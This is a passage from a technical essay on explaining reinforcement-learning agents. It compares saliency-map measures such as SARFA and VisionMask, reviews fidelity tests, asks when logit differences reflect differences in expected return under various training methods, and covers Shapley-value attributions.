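$$S = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a (z'_a - z_a)^2,$$

where $z'_a$ is the logit of action $a$ after the blur. They used logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. However, like Nainani's distance between two runs, the score is not shift-invariant. Pong has six actions, and if a blur adds 2 to all six logits, the score is ½ × 6 × 2² = 12, even though the policy is unchanged. If another blur lowers the target's logit by 1 and raises a rival's by 1, the score is only 1, even though the odds of the target over that rival fall by a factor of 7.4.

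The score can be split to show where this comes from. With $\delta_a = z'_a - z_a$ for the change in each of $n$ logits and $\bar\delta$ for the average change,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \delta_a^2 = \frac{n}{2}\,\bar\delta^{\,2} + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{a<b} (\delta_a - \delta_b)^2.$$

The term with $\bar\delta$ is the shared shift, which has no effect on the policy. The other term adds up the squared changes in the logit differences between all pairs of actions. Subtracting the mean from each run's logits before comparing them removes the shared shift. The resulting score still combines all the pairs, so it can be high for a region that affects only two unlikely actions. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the region raised or lowered the target action's logit relative to the others.

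Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove whole objects by painting them in the background colour. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, also use such object saliency maps. The score is the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $s_o$ is the state without the object. Li and colleagues call an object "good" if $w$ is positive and "bad" if it is negative. But a single Q-value also changes when the whole situation gets better or worse. A spare life may raise the Q-values of all actions equally, which makes it a good object with no bearing on which way to turn.

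*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to argue against both measures. White's bishop moves to b6, where it is protected by a knight and traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so these measures mark the queen as important even though it plays no part in the trap. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive, so the half squared distance marks the pawn as important too.

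Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures the drop in the target action's share:

$$\Delta p = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}} - \frac{e^{Q(s',a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)}}.$$

A change that raises or lowers all Q-values equally cancels here. SARFA then leaves out the target, applies a softmax to the remaining actions, and computes the KL divergence $D$ between their shares after and before the perturbation. It converts $D$ into a similarity $K$, which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and approaches 0 as they shift among themselves. The score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$:

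$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. An ordinary average would give a score of 0.5 to a region that changes nothing, because such a region has a $\Delta p$ of 0 and a $K$ of 1.

The plain alternative is the drop in the logit difference between the target and one rival:

$$(z_a - z_b) - (z'_a - z'_b).$$

Suppose the agent at the junction sees a torch, a sign that points to the exit, and a monster straight ahead. Its logits are 2.0 for left, 1.0 for right and -1.0 for forward. The table shows every measure applied to these logits so that the scores are comparable.

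| Object removed | New logits (left, right, forward) | Half squared distance | Drop in left's logit | SARFA | Drop in left minus right | Drop in left minus forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torch | 4, 3, 1 | 6.0 | -2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 1, 2, -1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Monster | 2, 1, 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 3.0 |

Removing the torch leaves the policy unchanged, and the sign is the only object whose removal makes "right" the preferred action. The half squared distance nevertheless ranks the torch highest and the sign lowest, while SARFA ranks both correctly.

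The monster is harder to judge because it does not affect the preference for left over right but is the main reason the agent prefers left to forward. SARFA combines these two comparisons in one number, and its discount lowers the monster's score from 0.44 to 0.36 because removing the monster changes the balance between right and forward. Puri and colleagues intend this, since they want the pawn on c6 to drop out of the map. But someone who asks why the bishop went to b6 rather than b4 needs to know about the pawn. The logit difference between those two moves can be used to measure the pawn's effect, but this approach requires choosing a rival action and drawing a separate map for each one.

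### The scale of the Q-values

SARFA applies a softmax to Q-values as if they were logits, so its scores depend on the units of reward. In the maze, the Q-values are 0.86 for left, 0.84 for right and 0.74 for forward. If removing the sign swaps the values of left and right, the softmax probability of left falls by only 0.007, and the SARFA score is about 0.01. If the exit were worth 100 points instead of 1, a greedy agent would make the same choices, but the Q-values would be 86, 84 and 74, and the same swap would give a score of 0.86.

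A plain difference of Q-values also grows a hundredfold, but it grows equally for every region, so the ranking of the regions stays the same. SARFA's ranking can change because the softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. The scale can vary even within one game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports Q-values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others for the same Ms. Pac-Man agent.

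The units of a policy network's logits are not arbitrary, because the agent samples its actions from their softmax. Puri and colleagues describe SARFA in terms of Q-values throughout, but their Atari examples use the actor-critic agents of Greydanus and colleagues, which output logits. In those examples, $\Delta p$ is presumably the change in the action's actual probability, which barely changes when the agent is almost certain to take that action.

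### Maps that help people

Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map of the pieces that led Stockfish, a strong chess engine, to choose its move.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
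| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with either of the older kinds. According to the paper's text, the maps of Iyer and colleagues were marginally better than none, but this contradicts the paper's figures. In a separate test, three stronger players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the majority's choices more closely than the older maps did.

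These results show that SARFA finds pieces that matter to the solution. They are weaker evidence of *faithfulness* (also called fidelity), meaning that a map marks the parts of the input that the agent's output depends on. A strong player could draw a helpful map without running Stockfish. And if an agent relied on an irrelevant detail, a faithful map would probably confuse people. Huber and colleagues similarly object that user studies may measure only how convincing a map looks.

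Greydanus and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness by building agents with a known weakness. They added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most probable action, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds played well and looked alike, but their maps clearly differed. Among 31 students who watched both kinds play Breakout, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 percent once they saw the maps. The method can therefore detect a strong dependence on a known cue, though the test did not compare different output measures.

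### Tests of fidelity

Huber and colleagues ran such a comparison on Q-networks for four Atari games. As a sanity check, they first replaced learned weights with random ones, which should change a map if it reflects what the network has learned. Randomising the output layer changed the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method relatively little. Using black circles instead of blur made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the learned weights.

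The formula suggests a reason. If a perturbation changes the last hidden layer by a vector $u$, each output changes by the dot product of $u$ with that action's readout vector. With random readout vectors, the sum of the squared changes is on average proportional to the squared length of $u$. The map then mostly shows where perturbing the observation changes the hidden layer, regardless of the output layer's weights. A logit difference changes by $d \cdot u$, where $d$ is the preference direction, so its change depends on the particular weights of the two actions. Huber and colleagues tested the chosen action's output rather than a difference between two actions, but the same reasoning applies to both.

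Their other test starts with a fully hidden frame and uncovers about 1.2 percent of the pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the output should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured the Q-network's Q-value for the chosen action, relative to its value in the full frame, and the action's advantage. One of the methods, occlusion sensitivity, covers patches of the frame and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, much as object saliency does. The scores below are for tests in which the hidden pixels were black.

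| Game and output measured | SARFA | Occlusion sensitivity | Greydanus and colleagues | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.70 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.83 | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 1.53 | 5.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

SARFA is best at finding what distinguishes the chosen action from the others, while occlusion sensitivity is best at finding what makes a state good or bad. For example, the score display is a good clue to a state's value. The other methods regularly highlighted it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did.

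The ranking also depends on how the test hides pixels. When Huber and colleagues covered pixels in the Ms. Pac-Man frames with random ones instead of black, SARFA's advantage score fell to -0.74, below the -0.22 of a random map. Switching SARFA's own perturbation to blur raised the score to 1.12, the best result for that test, but this version did little better than a random map when the test used black pixels. Each map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of perturbation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, lists the same dependence on how pixels are hidden as a weakness in tests of medical image classifiers, along with sensitivity to the size of the perturbed regions and to which class's output the test records.

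### Moving the bricks

Even when a saliency map accurately shows which regions matter, people can still be wrong about why they matter. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims went beyond what was salient and proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

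Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. A blur produces a frame that the game could never show, so they used versions of Atari games in which they could change the game's state and let the game draw the new frame. In Breakout, maps often highlight a tunnel that the ball has cut through the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, its strength varied with the tunnel's position, and the pattern also changed when the bricks were reflected.

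In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. They also measured almost no relationship between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, whether the enemies moved by themselves or the experimenters moved them, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they came closer.

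These results refute people's explanations of the maps, but the maps may still be right about the frames they came from, since a network may respond to a tunnel in one place and not in another. Atrey and colleagues also used only gradients of the outputs and the two older perturbation measures, none of which compares the target with a rival. Moving the bricks and recording the left logit minus the right logit would test more directly whether the tunnel affects where the agent moves its paddle.

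*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) responds to this critique by pairing saliency maps with tests of behaviour. The paper adds up the saliency within each object and averages it over many frames. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the total saliency in two kinds of Q-learning agent and about 20 percent in two kinds of actor-critic agent. Changing the colour of the bricks made the Q-learning agents fail almost completely during much of training, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall affected neither group.

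In a version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. The Breakout and Pong patterns also appeared with other saliency methods, including perturbation. These results are good evidence that the maps can predict what an agent relies on. But the main method traces saliency through a layer that the actor and critic share, so it does not isolate the reasons for choosing one action over another.

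### Learning the mask

Perturbing one region at a time can miss regions that back each other up, just as noising one attention head at a time can miss backup heads. If either of two signs is enough to send the agent left, neither appears on the saliency map. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that removing pieces cannot reveal the importance of an empty square.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a second network, VisionMask, to draw one mask for each action, which avoids testing regions separately. The parts of the frame that an action's mask keeps should make the agent choose that action, and the remaining parts should leave it undecided. One term of the training loss compares the target action's logit with the other actions' logits in the same run of the policy, so it uses logit differences. Another term compares the target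 action's logit under its own mask with its logit under the other actions' masks. Those logits come from different runs, so this term is not shift-invariant.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose its original action in 98.7 percent of test frames when it saw only the parts of the frame that VisionMask kept, compared with 42.4 percent for SARFA and 46.1 percent for the method of Greydanus and colleagues. The gap was much smaller in a driving simulation, where VisionMask scored 98.1 percent and SARFA 97.6 percent.

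VisionMask is trained to produce masks that reproduce the agent's action and the older methods are not, so the comparison favours VisionMask. A trained mask might also reproduce the action by creating an unusual picture that triggers it, much as trained directions in activation patching can exploit unused pathways. Zuo and colleagues partly address this by removing highlighted objects. When they removed a plant that the mask had marked in Super Mario Bros, the agent jumped right instead of moving left. In their user study, more than 89 percent of 63 participants found the maps helpful, but the study did not measure faithfulness or how well participants could predict the agent's actions.

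### When the action never changes

Methods that explain only the chosen action fail if the agent always chooses the same one. One Ms. Pac-Man agent in *ReShap* picked action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and a RoadRunner agent trained with the same algorithm picked action 4 in all 278,159. Shapley values, which divide an output among input features, were negligible for both agents. A decision tree trained to imitate either agent shrank to a single leaf, which predicted every choice correctly without using the observation.

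A map of the logit difference could reveal influences that a map of the chosen action misses. Suppose action 8 leads its strongest rival by 6 logits in one frame, and blurring a ghost cuts the lead to 1. The greedy choice stays the same, so a map of the chosen action shows nothing at the ghost, while a map of the logit difference shows a drop of 5 there. If the agent sampled its actions, blurring the ghost would lower the odds of action 8 over that rival from about 400 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. For a greedy agent, the ghost changes the size of the lead but not the action.

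## When the logit difference reflects a difference in expected return

At the junction, the action with the higher logit also has the higher Q-value, but the softmax does not guarantee this. Whether a higher logit for left than for right means that left has the higher expected return depends on how the network was trained.

Treating a logit difference as a difference in expected return is easiest to justify for Q-learning, which adjusts a network's outputs until they approximate Q-values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) applies Q-learning to a language model that looks for paths through a graph, and uses the model's logits as the Q-value estimates. A logit difference of 0.02 in such a model is an estimate that the expected return is 0.02 higher for moving to one node than to another. The estimate can be wrong, and Schulman, Chen and Abbeel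 (2017) point out in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that Q-learning can work well even though its estimated Q-values are very inaccurate.

A policy network has no such target, so any link between its logits and the return has to come from its training rule.

### Training with an entropy bonus

The *entropy* of a policy in a state, $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, is 0 when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Many training programs include a bonus equal to the entropy multiplied by a constant $\tau$, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. Researchers also call $\tau$ a temperature, but it is a training setting, separate from the temperature used to sample actions from the trained agent.

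Take one state with fixed Q-values. The best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) - \tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a),$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, every action satisfies

$$Q(a) - \tau\,(\log \pi(a) + 1) + \lambda = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the constraint. Subtracting the equation for the rival $b$ from the one for the target $a$ leaves

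$$z_a - z_b = \frac{Q(a) - Q(b)}{\tau}.$$

Here the logit difference has the same sign as the difference in Q-values, but its size depends on the temperature. With Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, the logit difference is 1.0 at a temperature of 0.1 and 10 at a temperature of 0.01. The better action is therefore 2.7 times as probable as the other at the higher temperature and 22,000 times as probable at the lower one, even though the Q-values are the same. Richemond and Maginnis (2017) note in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence* that a temperature of zero gives back standard Q-learning, where the best action takes all the probability.

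With three or more actions, an analyst who has the Q-values can test the relation, because one temperature must fit every pair. The unrounded Q-values at the junction are 0.860 for left, 0.843 for right and 0.740 for forward. Left and right imply a temperature of 0.017, while left and forward imply 0.040, so the policy is not at this kind of optimum, even though its logits rank the actions correctly.

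Sutton and Barto's remark that action preferences have no interpretation in terms of reward therefore has an exception. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), which also uses the term "action preferences", states that at a fixed point of training with entropy regularization, they equal the Q-values divided by the temperature, plus a constant for each state. The constant cancels when one action's logit is subtracted from another's, so the logit difference equals the difference in Q-values divided by the temperature.

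In Schulman and colleagues' version of the formula, the Q-values include both reward and the entropy bonuses that the agent will collect later. Suppose that discounting is negligible, left leads to a guaranteed return of 1.0, and right leads to a room with two doors, each with a return of 0.95. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice between the doors adds a bonus of 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, so right has a Q-value of 1.02. The logit difference is then about 0.2 in favour of right, even though right has the lower return. Other algorithms, including the usual version of A3C, add only the current state's entropy to each update, so the formula holds with ordinary Q-values.

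Schulman and colleagues also show that policy-gradient methods and Q-learning largely coincide when both are entropy-regularised. The gradient of the squared error in entropy-regularised Q-learning splits into a policy-gradient term and a term that fits the state value. The same network can therefore be treated as either a policy or a set of Q-value estimates.

All of this describes the end point of training. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, measured the distance to it for a problem with a single state. They multiplied the logits by the temperature, subtracted the rewards and removed the mean, which gives zero exactly when the formula holds. With step size $\eta$, each update shrinks this distance at least by the factor

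$$1 - \tau \eta \min_a \pi(a).$$

A logit difference is least likely to match the formula when it compares a common action with a very rare one. For example, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.1 and a temperature of 0.01, the formula gives a logit difference of 90. The worse action would then have a probability of about $10^{-39}$, which no real training run would reach.

### Logits that accumulate

Without an entropy bonus, the best policy normally puts all its probability on the best action, which would require an infinite logit difference. Training always ends before reaching that point, so the logits depend on the updates made along the way and on when training stopped.

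Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse two such routes for a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate logit for every action in every state. In one of them, *natural policy gradient*, the update corrects for how strongly each logit affects the policy's behaviour. It reduces to adding a multiple of the advantage:

$$z_a \leftarrow z_a + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\, A(s,a).$$

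How often the agent visits the state does not affect the update. In a one-step problem, where $\gamma$ is 0, every update adds $\eta$ times the difference in reward to the logit difference. With a step size of 0.1 and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the logit difference reaches 1.0 after 100 updates and 10 after 1,000. The entropy bonus gave the same values at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01, but here the objective stays the same and only the number of updates changes.

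In longer tasks, Q-values change as the policy improves, and old values stay in the sum. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, write the policy after many updates in a form that gives

$$z_a - z_b = \left(z_a - z_b\right)_{\text{start}} + \sum_i \eta_i \left[Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_i}(s,b)\right],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy at update $i$. Suppose the right-hand corridor leads to a room where the agent at first takes the wrong door, so that for 100 updates right is worth 0.5 less than left. With a step size of 0.1, left builds up a lead of 5.0. The agent then learns which door to take, and right becomes worth 0.1 more than left. Each further update cuts the lead by only 0.01, so the logits favour left for another 500 updates.

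### Rare states and rare actions

Ordinary policy gradient does not make the same correction. Agarwal and colleagues give the slope of the expected return with respect to one logit:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_a} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The update therefore depends on the advantage, how often the agent reaches the state, and how often it takes the action there. At the junction, forward's advantage is about 13 times as negative as right's. But the agent rarely goes forward, so forward's logit falls less than twice as fast as right's.

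This weighting also changes how the logit difference grows. With two actions in a one-step problem, an update adds

$$2\eta\, p\,(1-p)\,(r_a - r_b),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better action. Growth slows to a crawl as $p$ approaches 1. The table starts from equal logits and uses a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients.

| Updates | Natural, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | Natural, rewards 1.0 and 0.1 | Ordinary, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | Ordinary, rewards 1.0 and 0.1 |
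|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

Under natural policy gradient, the logit differences for the two choices keep the same ratio as their stakes throughout training. The ordinary gradient shrinks this ratio, so that a ninefold difference in stakes produces logit differences of 5.2 and 7.5.

The sign can be wrong for a long time too. Mei and colleagues ran the ordinary gradient on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. At the start of this second run, the second action's advantage is a little lower than the first's, but its probability is five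 times as high, so by the formula its logit rises more than four times as fast. The experiment used exact gradients, so sampling noise played no part.

In a state that the agent never reaches, $d(s)$ is zero and training does not change the logits. Mei and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy never stops making bad choices in one state because of this. The logit differences in that state reflect only their initial values.

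### Shared weights

Most agents use a neural network instead of a table, and many learn by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which estimates advantages from sampled episodes and removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much on any one batch. As in the tabular case, PPO learns only from actions the agent tries in states it reaches, and the size of the logit differences depends on how long the agent trains.

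The separation between states does not carry over, because all states share the network's weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive the effect of one small update. If the network trains on response $y$ to problem $x$, the log probability of response $y'$ to problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta \left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x')\right] A(x,y).$$

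The bracket measures how similarly the two log probabilities respond to changes in the weights. In a tabular policy, it is zero for two different states because they share no logits. In a neural network, it can be positive or negative, so a logit difference in a state the agent never visited may come from what it learned in other states.

Nguyen and colleagues found harmful effects of this kind in language models rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose during training, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer problems at least once in 256 attempts than the original model did. It also gave less and less probability to correct solutions that the original model had produced, although these would still have earned the full reward. Neither PPO's limit on updates nor a penalty for departing from the original model prevented this.

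Even with an entropy bonus, the logit difference does not exactly measure the difference in expected return. Many PPO programs divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so a fixed bonus corresponds to a temperature that changes during training. If a PPO agent often visits a state and has tried both actions there many times, a positive logit difference is fair evidence that the target action earns more, but the size of the difference is poor evidence of how much more.

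### Imitation

If a decision transformer fits its recordings well, its logit difference is the log ratio of two frequencies among the episodes that reached the requested return. Bayes' rule splits this ratio into two parts. With $R$ for the requested return,

$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} + \log \frac{P(R \mid s,a)}{P(R \mid s,b)}.$$

The term with $P(a \mid s)$ compares how often the recorded agents took each action, and the other term compares how often each action led to the requested return.

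Suppose 900 of 1,000 recorded agents turned left at the junction and 100 turned right. Thirty percent of those that turned left found the exit and earned 1, compared with 90 percent of those that turned right. Agents that didn't find the exit earned 0.

| Requested return | Part due to habit | Part due to the return | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | -1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 4.14 |

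Even when the user asks for success, the model favours left out of habit, although going right succeeds three times as often. The habit is the same in both rows, so comparing the two requests cancels its effect. Raising the requested return from 0 to 1 lowers the logit difference by 3.04, which correctly shows that success is more common on the right.

The comparison still concerns the probability of one particular return, which can rank actions differently from the expected return. For example, left might always earn 0.5, while right earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Requesting a return of 1 then favours right, even though its expected return is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for left.

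MemoryDT, the gridworld model from the patching experiments, can strongly favour an action that leads to failure when the requested return is zero. In one situation that Joseph describes in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the instruction is a key and the ball is on the right. With a reward-to-go of 0, the model turns right towards the ball 88 percent of the time. Its log odds for that turn against all other actions are 2.0, even though the turn leads to a return of zero. This is consistent with successful training, because turning towards the wrong object was common among recordings that ended with a return of zero.

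MemoryDT's recordings also mix episodes sampled at temperatures of 1 and 5. If the original agent had only two actions and favoured one by 5.0 logits, an imitator trained on this mix would learn a logit difference of about 1.5.

With a reward-to-go of 0, MemoryDT also gives some probability to useless actions such as "drop" and "done". According to Joseph, the original agent took such actions because they reduced its reward very little and increased its entropy bonus, and the high temperature made them more frequent. MemoryDT never received that bonus, but the bonus still affects its logits.

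### Language models with a reference model

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in the same way as for the entropy bonus. The log probability of a response equals its log probability under the reference model, plus its reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant. For two candidate tokens, the corresponding result is

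$$z_a - z_b = \left(z_a - z_b\right)_{\text{reference}} + \frac{Q(a) - Q(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model favours token $b$ by 4.0 logits, but token $a$ has a Q-value 1.0 higher. At the optimum, the trained model favours $a$ by 6.0 logits if $\beta = 0.1$, but still favours $b$ by 2.0 if $\beta = 0.5$. To recover the difference in Q-value, an analyst must run both models on the same text, subtract the reference model's logit difference from the trained model's, and multiply by $\beta$. In the first case this gives 0.1 × (6.0 + 4.0) = 1.0. These Q-values, like those of Schulman and colleagues, include later penalties as well as rewards.

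*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a different convention that is easy to misread. It includes the reference model's log probability in the Q-value, so the language model's logits are its Q-values. The policy is the same under both conventions, but a difference between two of these Q-values includes the difference in the reference model's log probabilities as if it were reward.

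Rafailov and colleagues study *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, without a separate reward model. In theory, $\beta$ times the log ratio of the trained model's probability for a token to the reference model's is that token's advantage. They tried this on a summary of a post about a job offer, introducing errors by changing the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The scores picked out the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere. This is a single example, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it very hard.

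A broader experiment used *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. If probability under the trained model reflects return, searching for more probable texts should produce better ones. Keeping five candidates raised by 10 to 15 percent the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-preferred ones. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered that share, so higher probability went with higher quality only over a limited range.

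The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, but training often changes it. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1. The correct answers have the same advantage, but under the ordinary gradient the logit of the more probable one rises twice as much, so its lead grows even though the rewards are equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such concentration to the goal of maximising expected return, and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small $\beta$ worsens the concentration when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, because putting all the probability on one correct answer is easy to learn. A large logit difference between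 two answers may therefore mean only that one of them was more probable from the start.

### Is "preference" the right word?

To say that an agent prefers left to right can mean simply that it chooses left more often when both are available. In this behavioural sense, the logit difference measures preference by definition for any agent that samples its actions, however it was trained. Sutton and Barto's use of "preference" fits this sense. In the same sense, MemoryDT prefers the losing object when the user requests a return of 0, and a model may prefer one of two equally good answers.

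On the evaluative reading, a network prefers left only if it represents the outcome of going left as better and chooses left because of that representation. Joseph comes close to this reading in writing that MemoryDT "does 'know'" which action makes it lose. But a model that had only learned which turns accompany a return of 0 would behave the same way.

Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward function, given a penalty of the kind above. One can find such a function by treating the logits as Q-values, computing the value of each partial text from them and solving for the rewards consistent with both. This works equally well for a model with random weights, so the existence of such a reward function is no evidence that the model evaluates anything. A reward function would be informative if it were simple and correctly predicted the model's choices in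 new situations.

The two readings can conflict within one network. In nearly all of the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's value output favoured a different move from its policy. Leela preferred the move it played in the behavioural sense, but if the value output is the better guide to how the network evaluates the moves, it preferred the other move in the evaluative sense.

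## Explanations measured in return

Leela's policy and value output can favour different moves because the policy chooses the move and the value output predicts the result. In the terms of Beechey and colleagues, a logit difference measures behaviour, a critic's estimate of the return is a prediction, and the expected return is an outcome. The same road sign or chess piece can matter a great deal to one of these three and not at all to another.

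### Dividing credit among features

To compare the three, Beechey and colleagues apply *Shapley values* to each. Shapley values come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Their introductory example is a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party gets a third of the credit for passing a vote, despite their different sizes.

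For an agent, the players are the features of the state, such as its coordinates in a maze. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(C)$ the result when only the features in $C$ are available. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

The credit for feature $i$ is the average change in the result when that feature becomes available, taken over every order in which the features could appear. The credits add up to the difference between the result with all features available and the result with none. Features that always make the same difference get the same credit, and if two results are added together, each feature's credits are added too. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other way of dividing the credit has all these properties.

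The same formula explains three different things, depending on what $v$ measures:

- For behaviour, it is the probability of an action.
- For outcomes, it is the expected return when the agent has only the features in $C$ in this state and all features everywhere else.
- For predictions, it is the return that an observer would forecast from the features in $C$.

The formula would also work for a logit difference. A feature's credit for the left logit minus the right logit would be its credit for the left logit minus its credit for the right logit.

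*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses the example of an agent at a junction to show why the choice of $v$ matters. The agent turns left if it observes a road sign and right otherwise, but both routes are equally short. The sign therefore explains which way the agent turns but contributes nothing to its performance.

Their later paper gives a numerical version with two junctions. The sign at the first junction points right and shows a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right, although the route to the left is just as long. The sign at the second junction points left and shows 2 miles. The car turns left, since a right turn would take it off the map and end the episode. Each move has a reward of −1 and arriving has a reward of 10, so the undiscounted return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

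When some features are missing, the calculation averages the car's behaviour over the states it visits that match the remaining features. With no features, the car turns each way half the time. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to tell the two junctions apart, so these two features always get equal credit. The table shows how much credit each gets.

| Quantity explained | First junction | Second junction |
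|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | -0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so there is no credit to share. At the second, a car that guesses has an expected return of 4, and seeing the sign raises that to 9. An observer who knows nothing predicts 8.5, the average of the two junctions. Seeing the first sign lowers that prediction to 8, because it shows that the car has further to go.

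The equal split between arrow and distance depends on how the calculation treats missing features. Even if the car's program read only the arrow, this calculation would still give the distance half the credit, because the distance reveals which way the arrow points. If the car instead guesses whenever the arrow is missing, the arrow gets the full 0.5 for the turn and the distance gets nothing. Filling in missing features at random from other visited states also gives an unused feature no credit, but it can create a state that never occurs, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. Activation patching can similarly create unusual combinations of activations.

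Even when only one action is best, a feature's credit for the choice of that action can differ from its credit for the return. In one square of a gridworld that Beechey and colleagues tested in 2023, the agent's x coordinate got more credit than its y coordinate for the probability of going north, the best move. The two coordinates got equal credit for the return because the x coordinate also made east, the worst move, more likely. The logit difference between north and east would be sensitive to that effect, but it wouldn't include how much return the agent loses by going east.

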